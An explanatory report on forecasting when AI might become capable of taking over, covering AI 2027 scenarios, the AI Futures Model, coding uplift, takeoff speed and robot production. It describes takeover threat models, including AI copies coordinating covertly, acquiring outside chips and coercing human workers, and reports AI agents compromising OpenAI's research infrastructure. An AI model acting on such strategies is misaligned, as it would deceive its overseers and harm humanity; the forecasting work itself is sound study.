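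They settle for a deal instead. In December 2027 they offer to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe, and the American side accepts. The story has no takeover, but humanity permanently loses most of what it could have had in space. Veld thought it equally believable that the deal would collapse, leading to a world war and an attempted takeover, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo found the events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but added that similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises.

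The matching dates in the two stories are not independent evidence for 2027, because Veld kept the original timeline to show the effects of the other changes. Veld wrote that much the same events could unfold in 2030 or 2035. How fast AI progressed after reaching human level would matter more to the plot than the year it started.

Competition between AIs can force them to attempt a takeover sooner. Agent-5 can wait until 2030 because nothing threatens its position, whereas Veld's AIs have to act within weeks. Competition also raises how capable an AI must be to take over. Veld believes that Agent-4 and its ally would have succeeded if the loyal AI had taken longer to overtake them. The date when an AI becomes capable of disempowering humanity therefore depends partly on how capable the AIs defending humanity are by then.

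## How is the arrival of automated AI research forecast?

Most takeover dates start from the automation of AI research. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over its developer's coding in March 2027, and the later dates depend on how much faster research goes from then on. Forecasters define this starting point in several ways:

- An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
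- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers at all, over a team of the world's best researchers with no AI.
- At "AI R&D parity", a term Greenblatt takes from Cotra, a company would do better to dismiss everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020.
- At full automation, as Greenblatt uses the phrase, dismissing all those people would slow research by only about 5%.

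An AC might still need people to tell it which experiments are worth running, so it should usually arrive before the others.

### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed public forecast of these milestones comes from the AI Futures Model, which the team behind *AI 2027* released in late 2025 and has revised several times since. It works in four steps:

1. The model measures AI progress in "effective compute", meaning the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for better software. If a new algorithm reaches the same ability with half the computing power, effective compute doubles without anyone buying a chip.
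2. It projects how fast effective compute will grow, given the supply of chips and the amount of research labor. That labor comes from both people and AI agents, so better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI.
3. It sets the level of effective compute at which an AC would exist, and finds the date when the projection reaches that level.
4. It repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain numbers, which produces a range of dates with a probability for each.

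Effective compute is a simplification. The AI Futures Project concedes that it is becoming harder to defend the idea of a single quantity that determines what an AI can do.

The resulting dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down. The team settled on this condition only in August 2026. Before then, its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some team members assumed there would be none.

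The third step is the hardest because nobody has seen an AC. The forecasters have to infer the required level from something they can observe, and by August they had three ways to do it.

### Time horizons

The original model used only METR's time horizons, extending their upward trend until they reached the length of task that an automated coder (AC) would have to handle. Time horizons are easier to measure than the alternatives, but nobody knows what horizon an AC needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the required horizon from three years to one. The update assumed that horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months, so this change alone moves the forecast arrival of an AC six or seven months earlier.

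Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend is exponential, with each doubling taking the same time, or "superexponential", with each taking less time than the last. One argument for the second view is that an AI able to notice and fix its own mistakes can keep working almost indefinitely, so going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks might be easier than going from one day to ten. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to one of about 2,000 hours, or one working year, takes seven doublings. At a steady four months each, they take 28 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, they take about 16 months.

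An AI's time horizon also depends on the kind of task. In April 2026, Greenblatt reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI had completed software projects that would take people months or years. The projects needed few new ideas and took little effort and few resources to check, so the AI could write its own tests and keep improving its work until it passed them. Greenblatt estimated that horizons on such projects were about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies were a half to a third as long as on METR's. The same AI's horizon could therefore be 40 to 60 times as long on the easily checked projects as on typical company tasks, a difference of more than five doublings, or about two years of progress.

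Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a much larger gap between METR's tasks and real work, using data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, METR's trend implied horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. A constant gap would delay the AC by a fixed amount, but if this slower growth continues, the delay will keep growing. In April, Greenblatt had seen no sign of the gap growing rapidly.

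### Coding uplift

Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, is more informative than the share of code that AI writes. In late 2025, AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's code, but employees said it made them only 20% to 40% faster, as Greenblatt noted for Redwood Research. The model's developers gave uplift the most weight in August 2026, mainly because they find it easier to guess how much uplift an automated coder (AC) would provide than what time horizon it would have.

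An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of this method tracks the amount above 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists Kokotajlo's median estimates as an uplift of 2x in August 2026, an uplift of 20x when an AC arrives, and a doubling time of five months. On these estimates, the amount above 1 must grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028.

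The table shows how the date moves when one of Kokotajlo's estimates changes.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift from an AC | Months to go | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 2 months | 20x | 8.5 | About May 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
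| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |

Raising the uplift required for an AC to 32x, the full model's median, delays the forecast arrival by less than four months. The forecast depends much more on the doubling time, for which the evidence is thin. In a September 2025 survey, 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool reported a median uplift of 1.25x. By April 2026, employees using a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported an average of 4x. The amount above 1 had therefore grown twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. This doubling time was lengthened to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought that uplift was growing more slowly.

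The current speedup from AI is also uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the low end of the results from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value. METR itself thought the study's results were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

Greenblatt doubts the 4x figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that Anthropic published almost nothing about what it asked its employees. The employees might have meant that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. That is a much weaker claim than saying AI is as useful as having everyone do everything four times as fast, because people use AI for many low-value tasks they would otherwise skip. By the stronger standard, Greenblatt guessed that AI sped up Anthropic's employees by about 1.55x overall and 1.75x in research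 engineering. Using 1.75x in the simple calculation moves Kokotajlo's date only to July 2028.

In the full model, the doubling time can shorten as AI gets closer to being able to do every coding task. The model also allows for changes in the growth of computing power and in the number of human researchers. It takes today's uplift and the uplift's growth rate as inputs, and calculates the level of effective compute at which an AC would exist.

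### Revenue

The remaining method relates AI ability to the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer. The AI Futures Project measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and in August the best models were gaining about 15 points a year. The project expects revenue growth to slow, and uses median rates of fivefold to sevenfold a year. It then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an AC.

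A company's revenue is much easier to observe than how fast its engineers work, but revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company sets aside for customers. The guess about an AC's revenue could easily be far off. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a guess ten times too low makes the forecast 15 months too early.

Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The methods aren't fully independent, however. Each sets the required level of effective compute, but all three use the same projection of how fast effective compute will grow, so an error in that projection would shift all three dates. The same people also chose the numbers for every method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but accept that they may have been biased toward their existing views, and Lifland had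 seen the simple model's results before setting the uplift values.

The forecasts differ far more between authors than between methods. In August, the authors' final medians for the AC ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland, who moved the date later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

### titotal's critique

The team's earlier model, published alongside *AI 2027*, forecast a slightly stronger milestone called the superhuman coder. In 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique of that model.

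titotal objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. Lifland had given a 45% chance that time horizons would follow such a curve even without any help from AI in research. titotal argued that no data supported this and that the team had chosen its formula arbitrarily. The choice matters a great deal, because curves like this can reach infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, then infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, however short the time horizon was at the start. Choosing the curve therefore goes a long way toward choosing the date.

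titotal also argued that the data were too sparse to test the model, and sketched six different stories that fit them. The team had fitted a curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, but then used its own judgment to decide when AI would reach the top score. And a graph that the team had shared on social media didn't match what the model usually produced.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He apologized for the graph and agreed that the RE-Bench forecasts were inconsistent with the time-horizon trend. He also dropped one argument for superexponential growth. He accepted that the team should have explained its model better, including that even the "exponential" version sped up over time because it assumed AI would help with research.

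Lifland rejected the idea that a model should leave out important factors just because nobody can measure them yet. He agreed that the formula was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible. He still considered it a serious possibility that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027. A revised model gave this a chance of roughly 25% to 40%, though its medians were 2029 and 2030. Lifland thought the chance would be much lower, but still above 10%, if the model had no built-in superexponential growth.

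Some readers concluded that the model only put the authors' intuitions into mathematical form. Lifland admitted that he had probably adjusted some numbers unintentionally to fit his beliefs. The model is therefore more useful for working out what its authors' assumptions imply than for persuading people who don't share them. The uplift method addresses part of titotal's critique, because its results depend much less on the shape of the curve. But it still depends on estimates of current uplift and its growth, which come largely from surveys and personal judgment.

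### A surprise in November

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, which was the most aggressive.

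To speed up all AI progress 1.7 times, engineers would have to speed up by much more than that, because progress also depends on computing power. In a rough formula published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that if everyone at a company works X times faster but has no more computing power for experiments, research on algorithms goes about X^0.55 times faster. Algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs for the rest. By this formula, people working four times faster would speed up overall progress about 1.75 times, and a speedup of 1.7 requires people to work about 3.7 times faster. That is close to the 4x figure that Greenblatt doubted in April, when he wrote that believing it would cut his median wait for an AC from four years to about 1.3.

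The team didn't have time to rebuild its model, so it kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for an SAR was February 2027. The date moved later when the team also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, because this ruled out many of the futures with the fastest growth. Simpler methods, such as extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down.

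The result for February 2027 deserves less weight than the others because it comes from futures to which the model gave a very low probability, and the authors couldn't determine why the model had been wrong. If the model leaves out something important, the futures that happened to match METR's estimate may be a poor guide to what comes next.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI contributed less to that acceleration, and better AI speeds up research less than the team assumed.

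### What the AI companies expect

Anthropic sent its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 to the White House in March 2025, and its co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that September that this was still roughly its view. To make the forecast easier to check, Greenblatt worked out for Redwood Research what would have to happen along the way for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027:

| Date | What the forecast would require |
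|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | AI can do all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI can do all AI research |

Greenblatt thought this schedule was far too fast, so his estimate was only 6%. But his April 2026 estimate for research engineering, 1.75x, almost matched the schedule's figure for March. That spring he raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. According to his Redwood Research post on large software tasks, he did so because several new models had exceeded his expectations and he expected companies to train much larger ones during 2026. He remained cautious because AI's judgment, for example about which research ideas to pursue, was improving more slowly than its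 other skills. His median for AI R&D parity was early 2031.

As of December 2026, Anthropic's forecast can still come true, and Greenblatt suggested judging it in July 2027. The team's February 2027 result for a superhuman AI researcher would fit Greenblatt's schedule, but its other methods give later dates. Powerful AI would also have to excel in most fields, not only AI research. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, which suggests that early 2027 is probably too soon.

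Clark has since forecast a less demanding milestone. X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026) reports that in May he gave a more than 60% chance that AI will carry out research and development on its own by the end of 2028. This is over twice the chance Greenblatt gave about a month earlier for much the same milestone.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would meet its targets of having an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI reached the first target on time, with an "intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

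OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes "strong progress" toward the March 2028 target. It reports that by mid-August, the AI agents used by OpenAI's researchers were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. An agent's day may be worth much less or much more than a person's, so this ratio does not measure uplift. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. In the previous six months, they had also stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

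The AI researcher that OpenAI plans for March 2028 would work "under human supervision", so it could meet OpenAI's target without being an SAR. A takeover forecast that starts from full automation therefore shouldn't start in March 2028.

Safety problems could also delay the target. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. But when it restricted work on a model called Astra in August, researchers quickly moved most of the freed computing power to other models. This suggests that restricting a single model may do little to slow research overall.

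Google DeepMind has defined two ability thresholds, one for accelerating AI research and one for automating it, but has not set a date for reaching them. In October 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch noted that Google's Gemini 4 Argon model had reached neither threshold, and gave a 31% chance that Google would report crossing one by the end of 2027. The chance that a Google model actually crosses one by then could be higher, because Google might be slow to test its strongest models or to publish the results.

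## How long after that could AI be capable of taking over?

An AI that has automated AI research may still be unable to control anything outside the company that built it. To date the capability to disempower humanity, a forecaster has to add two lengths of time to the starting milestone:

> date of the capability = date of the starting milestone + time until AI is intelligent enough + further time until AI has the physical means it needs

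The last term covers only the time remaining once AI is intelligent enough, because companies can build robots while AI is improving. It could be zero. For the same path of technological development, the date depends on what a takeover is assumed to require. Suppose an Automated Coder (AC) arrives in 2030, AI becomes superintelligent two years later, and AI-run industry needs three more years before it can manage without people. If AI can't take over while it depends on people, the capability arrives in 2035. If superintelligence is enough, it arrives in 2032. If a large number of AIs at about human level could do it, it might arrive in 2031.

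### What AI would need

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Liu and Writer, in the script of a video about AI forecasting, point out that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. A company that can train a human-level AI therefore already has the chips to run an enormous number of copies. In a 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects that by the time AI contributes more to AI research than people do, the field will have the equivalent of millions of researchers, up from thousands today.

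If having many copies of an AI is enough, AI could be capable of taking over almost as soon as AGI exists. But the copies would run on chips that companies own and can switch off, so the copies would have to cooperate without anyone noticing or find chips elsewhere. The more copies took part, the harder it would be to keep the plan secret. They would also depend on people for physical work.

Superintelligence is a much higher bar than AGI. Lifland told AXRP that the AI Futures Project defines a superintelligent AI as one that beats the best human at virtually every cognitive task, by at least twice the gap between the best human and the median human. *AI 2027* places the point of no return in the same month as superintelligence, when people still do most of the world's physical work.

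Self-sufficiency, in Cotra's sense, also depends on what companies have built. If everyone suddenly died while people were still running the power stations, even a brilliant AI might not get enough robots working in time to keep its chips powered. Cotra doubts that this would hold AI back for long, because AI companies and chipmakers have strong reasons to automate their own work. She expects them to do so within a couple of years of AI becoming capable of it. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist by early 2031, though AI could take control before then.

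In their Asterisk conversation, Cotra and Lee discussed an intermediate case, in which AI makes all the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the physical jobs that robots can't. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough, working alongside millions of robots. Lee guessed tens of millions, because mines, forests and telephone poles are spread around the world and each needs somebody nearby. Even so, Lee thought such a society would be possible at least a decade before robots could do everything. He hoped people wouldn't put up with it, so AI would need to secure their cooperation, for example through money, persuasion or threats.

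To put limits on the date, Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post separates AI research from AI production, which covers everything from mines and power plants to chip factories. In either field, AI reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed the work up. Cotra thinks taking over would be "trivial" by the time AI reaches supremacy in production, so the capability should arrive before then. However, the gap between parity in research and supremacy in production could be long. Cotra warns that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median timeline of someone who expects it within a few years.

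### From automated research to superintelligence

*AI 2027* calculates the time between milestones by estimating how long human researchers would take without AI, then dividing by how much AI would speed them up. Lifland gave an example on the AXRP podcast in which people working without AI would need three years to get from an AI that can do all the coding to one that can do all the research. If AI makes research five times as fast, that step takes about seven months. The improved AI then speeds up the next step even more.

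But discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, progress keeps accelerating if doubling research effort, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. The same chips can then support twice as much AI research, which doubles the quality again, until something else limits progress. Estimates based on past research suggest a good chance that the quality would more than double, but it might not.

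In the AI Futures Model, the answer depends on two numbers. The first, β, is how many tenfold increases in the total research done so far it takes to make AI software ten times as efficient. The second, M, is how many tenfold increases in the pace of research result from that gain in efficiency. If AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, the pace is proportional to the total research raised to the power M/β, so each doubling of the total takes 2^(1 − M/β) times as long as the one before. If M is 20% larger than β, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If M is 20% smaller, each doubling takes about 15% longer, and progress slows.

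Lifland estimates β from the history of AI since the early 2010s. M is harder to estimate because it depends on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Based partly on surveys, Lifland guesses that the best researcher at an AI company gets about four times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. He then guesses how quickly AI will move through that range, based on how quickly it has passed through the human range in other fields. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers, and Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste is improving by about 10%.

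Research taste matters so much because experiments use scarce chips. An AI that could write any program instantly would still have to wait for its experiments to run. Lifland recalled that in the model, even unlimited coding labor makes software progress only about 15 times faster. Better taste produces more progress from the same chips, so he expects that any very fast takeoff would come mostly from taste.

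Training each new AI from scratch also takes months. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) treated training time and the cost of experiments as two further obstacles to a runaway feedback loop, and found possible ways around both. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) roughly estimated the delay from retraining with a spreadsheet model. In the model, retraining about doubles the length of the explosion if training runs initially take 30 days, and about triples it if they initially take 100. Unless the other assumptions are extreme, the explosion lasts more than seven months in the 30-day case and more than ten in the 100-day case. When the AI Futures Project began simulating training runs in August, its forecast takeoff became somewhat slower.

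Good training data could also run short. AI companies get much of it from human experts, who will be less useful once AI is better than they are. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this will slow AI progress but not stop it, because AIs that learn from practice can already produce data of superhuman quality.

### How long forecasters think this will take

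A 2023 model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calculated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of human work to being able to do all of it. He guessed that this would require about 10,000 times as much effective compute, with a possible range of 10 times to 100 million times. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a year of full automation.

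More recent work by Davidson and a colleague, Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, starts from fully automated AI research. It gives about a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years' worth of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years' worth in that time.

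To estimate the lag from these figures, a forecaster must also guess how much progress separates automated research from an AI capable of taking over. If the gap is three years of ordinary progress, there is about a 60% chance of closing it within a year. If it is ten years, the chance is about 20%. More chips would raise both probabilities.

*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* also uses an estimate by Greenblatt to describe what a very large explosion could produce. A company might start with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. After a million-fold improvement, it might have 30 million superintelligent AIs, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Even ignoring the increase in ability, the amount of thinking would grow from the equivalent of 900,000 people to 3.6 billion. An explosion this large would give AI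 both superintelligence and overwhelming numbers, so it would have whichever of the two a takeover required.

The table compares published estimates of the time between milestones.

| Source | From | To | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model, from Liu and Writer | AI can do 20% of human work | AI can do all of it | Median about 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than 10 months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years |
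| *AI 2027* | AI can do all coding | Superintelligence | 9 months |
| Lifland, on AXRP | AC | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 1.25 years |
| Lifland, on AXRP | AC | Superintelligence | Median 2 years, with a 20% chance of 10 years or more |
| Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | Parity in AI research | Supremacy in AI research | Less than 1 year |
| Alexander | AGI | Point of no return | Median 10 years, with a 25% chance of less than 3 years and a 25% chance of more than 50 |

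Alexander's median lag is five times Lifland's median for superintelligence, even though Lifland counts from an AC, which should come before AGI, where Alexander starts. This is partly because Alexander's lag includes time for AI to spread through the economy, while Lifland's figures cover only the time AI takes to become more intelligent.

Lifland's 20% chance of a decade or more comes partly from his expectation that AI companies can't keep adding chips and researchers at the current rate. If AI hasn't automated research by the 2030s, growth in both will slow, and so will progress. The AI Futures Model doesn't account for AI possibly speeding up the design and manufacture of chips, so Lifland and his co-author Brendan Halstead each adjust their own forecasts to allow for this.

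Halstead adjusts the length of takeoff, the time from an AC to AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Each simulation was randomly assigned a maximum takeoff of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. Halstead also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months, because real research may involve sequential steps that the model misses. The limits are round numbers chosen by judgment, so they are better evidence of what Halstead thinks the model gets wrong than of the exact length of takeoff.

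### Robots and factories

If AI can't take over without robots, the date also depends on how fast robots can be built. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how quickly output could grow with human engineers and workers in charge. Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The paper's example assumes that robots suddenly become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027 and that money is not a constraint. Even then, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The world's current output of the high-precision gears needed for robot joints would also be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

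Denain and Rivière conclude that by the end of 2030, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They find 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, a year after superintelligence arrives. AI managers would have to reach a higher production rate in one year than Denain and Rivière find plausible in three, although the robots in the story may not all be humanoids.

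Nobody knows how many robots a self-sufficient AI population would need. Cotra spoke of millions, while Lee had in mind 100 million to a billion and expected building that many to take 10 to 20 years after the first good prototype. If factories are making 7.5 million robots a year at the end of 2030, output then doubles every year, and no robots wear out, the total passes 100 million in 2034 and a billion in 2037. Needing ten times as many robots therefore adds only about three years. If output doubled every three years, that tenfold increase would add about ten years, so the speed of growth matters more than the exact number of robots.

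Output could grow very fast once robots build the factories that make more robots, a process forecasters call an industrial explosion. Binder (2026) estimated how fast in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today a country gains little by building far more factories than it can staff. If robots did the work, most of what the factories made could go into building more factories and robots. Binder calculated that such an economy, with 2017 production methods, could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years counting construction time. *The Industrial Explosion*, an earlier analysis, also found that fully automated robot factories could copy themselves about once a year.

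However, Binder's rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of machines. Today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double after AGI arrives. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that in this early period AI could raise physical output tenfold, which is more than three doublings, within a few years just by directing human workers. Binder deliberately assumed no new technology and no superintelligence, which may explain some of the difference.

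In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder looked for ways to speed up the later growth that need no new inventions. For example, a factory without people needs no offices, and a fast-growing economy does better with cheap machines that wear out quickly. Some old methods would also help. A 1947 steel mill used more workers than a modern one but much less machinery per ton of steel, which is an advantage when robot labor costs almost nothing. Together, these changes could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

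Construction time then becomes a bigger obstacle. In Binder's simplest model, capital would grow at a rate *a* if new machines started work immediately. If they take a time τ to build, the growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = *a*e^(−*g*τ), because the machines starting work today come from the smaller economy that existed when construction began. If τ is half a year, an economy that would otherwise double in 12 months takes about 16. One that would otherwise double in 6 months takes more than 9, an increase of over half.

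Some industries could also hold back the rest. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy as the tightest limit with current technology, because a power station takes a long time to produce enough to pay for its own replacement. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suspected that doubling advanced chip production every year would be the hardest part, but still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion.

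A superintelligent AI might not need this kind of industry. Cotra told Lee that AI in a data center could direct laboratory research leading to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to justify a very low probability for this. Lee thought such technology might take decades to develop. If Cotra is right, the physical lag could last only as long as the laboratory work, and forecasts of robot production would be of little use for estimating when AI could do without people.

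### Why the medians don't add up

Adding the median lag to the median date for the starting milestone can give a date that is years off. In an invented forecast, research automation arrives in 2028 (40% chance), 2031 (30%) or 2040 (30%), and the capability to disempower humanity follows after 1 year (60%) or 10 years (40%), whatever the starting date. Adding the median lag of 1 year to the median start of 2031 gives 2032, but the median date for the capability is 2038. The table lists every combination.

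| Start | Lag | Capability arrives | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 year | 2029 | 24% | 24% |
| 2031 | 1 year | 2032 | 18% | 42% |
| 2028 | 10 years | 2038 | 16% | 58% |
| 2031 | 10 years | 2041 | 12% | 88%, including the row below |
| 2040 | 1 year | 2041 | 18% | 88%, including the row above |
| 2040 | 10 years | 2050 | 12% | 100% |

The chance that AI is capable of taking over doesn't pass 50% until 2038, six years later than the medians suggest. Either a late start or a long lag is enough to delay the capability, and there is a 58% chance of at least one.

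Lifland's forecasts show the same effect. When he spoke to AXRP, his median for an AC was 2032, and his median for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2035. Those dates are three years apart, but his median for the time between the milestones was only 1.25 years. Using the three-year gap as the length of takeoff would more than double his estimate, and adding 1.25 years to 2032 would give a date almost two years before his second median. By August, Lifland had moved his median for the AC to January 2030, but combining his newer figures could lead to the same mistake.

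The invented forecast also leaves out what Lifland considers a strong link between the starting date and the length of the lag. If companies automate coding within a year, they will have needed relatively little additional computing power and few new ideas, which suggests that the remaining steps to superintelligence are also small. If automation comes late, the remaining steps are probably larger, and the supply of chips and researchers will be growing more slowly by then.

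The next table keeps the same chances for each start and each lag but pairs them differently. As far as possible, the middle column pairs the earliest starts with the shortest lags, and the right-hand column pairs them with the longest lags.

| Chance that the capability has arrived by the end of | Lag unrelated to start | Early start, short lag | Early start, long lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 24% | 40% | 0% |
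| 2032 | 42% | 60% | 30% |
| 2038 | 58% | 60% | 70% |
| 2041 | 88% | 70% | 100% |
| 2050 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If early starts bring short lags, the median is 2032. But the chance that the capability takes until 2050 rises from 12% to 30%, because a late start then always brings a long lag. Under Lifland's reasoning, early and very late dates are both more likely than if the lag were unrelated to the start, and evidence for an earlier start is also evidence for a shorter lag.

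The early arrival of the necessary abilities could mean a short wait for an AI that can take over through intelligence alone, but a long one for an AI that first needs an economy that runs without people. On the trends that Denain and Rivière describe, companies would be making only about 200,000 humanoid robots a year at the end of 2027, so an AI that became superintelligent in 2028 would have few robots to use. Cotra expects that if the abilities take several more years to arrive, companies will by then have automated much of the industry that supports AI, and newer AIs will be able to start running it quickly.

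## How have the authors of AI 2027 changed their dates?

Kokotajlo and Lifland, the main forecasters behind *AI 2027*, keep a public record of their median dates for AGI. They define AGI, which they also call Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table follows the history the AI Futures Project published in January 2026. The April 2026 entries are the January dates minus about 1.5 years, which is how far the team said both medians had moved.

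| Forecaster | When | Median for AGI | Reason or basis given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2018 | About 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| | Early 2020 | About 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| | November 2020 | 2030 | A 50% chance of the point of no return by 2030 |
| | August 2021 | 2029 | None |
| | December 2022 | 2027 | None, but he had joined OpenAI that year |
| | February 2025 | 2028 | Work by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic on the gap between test scores and real coding ability |
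| | August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Greenblatt |
| | November 2025 | 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| | January 2026 | December 2030 | The new AI Futures Model |
| | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Unexpectedly fast progress in AI coding |
| Lifland | 2021 | 2060 | Agreed with Karnofsky's estimate |
| | July 2022 | 2050 | AI improved much faster than he had predicted on tests of mathematics and general knowledge |
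| | January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten, but probably fast progress such as GPT-4 |
| | Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly, time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| | December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the *AI 2027* model, and high scores on RE-Bench |
| | April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model's dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder |
| | July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to that model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
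| | November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model |
| | January 2026 | January 2035 | The finished AI Futures Model, with his own adjustments |
| | April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Unexpectedly fast progress in AI coding |

Kokotajlo's first entries are rough because the project guessed the medians from probabilities he gave for 2040. The entry for November 2020 concerns the point of no return, which he thought could come before AGI, so his median for AGI may have been later than 2030 then. But by August 2021 his median had fallen to 2029, a drop of about 40 years in roughly three years, long before the team built a model.

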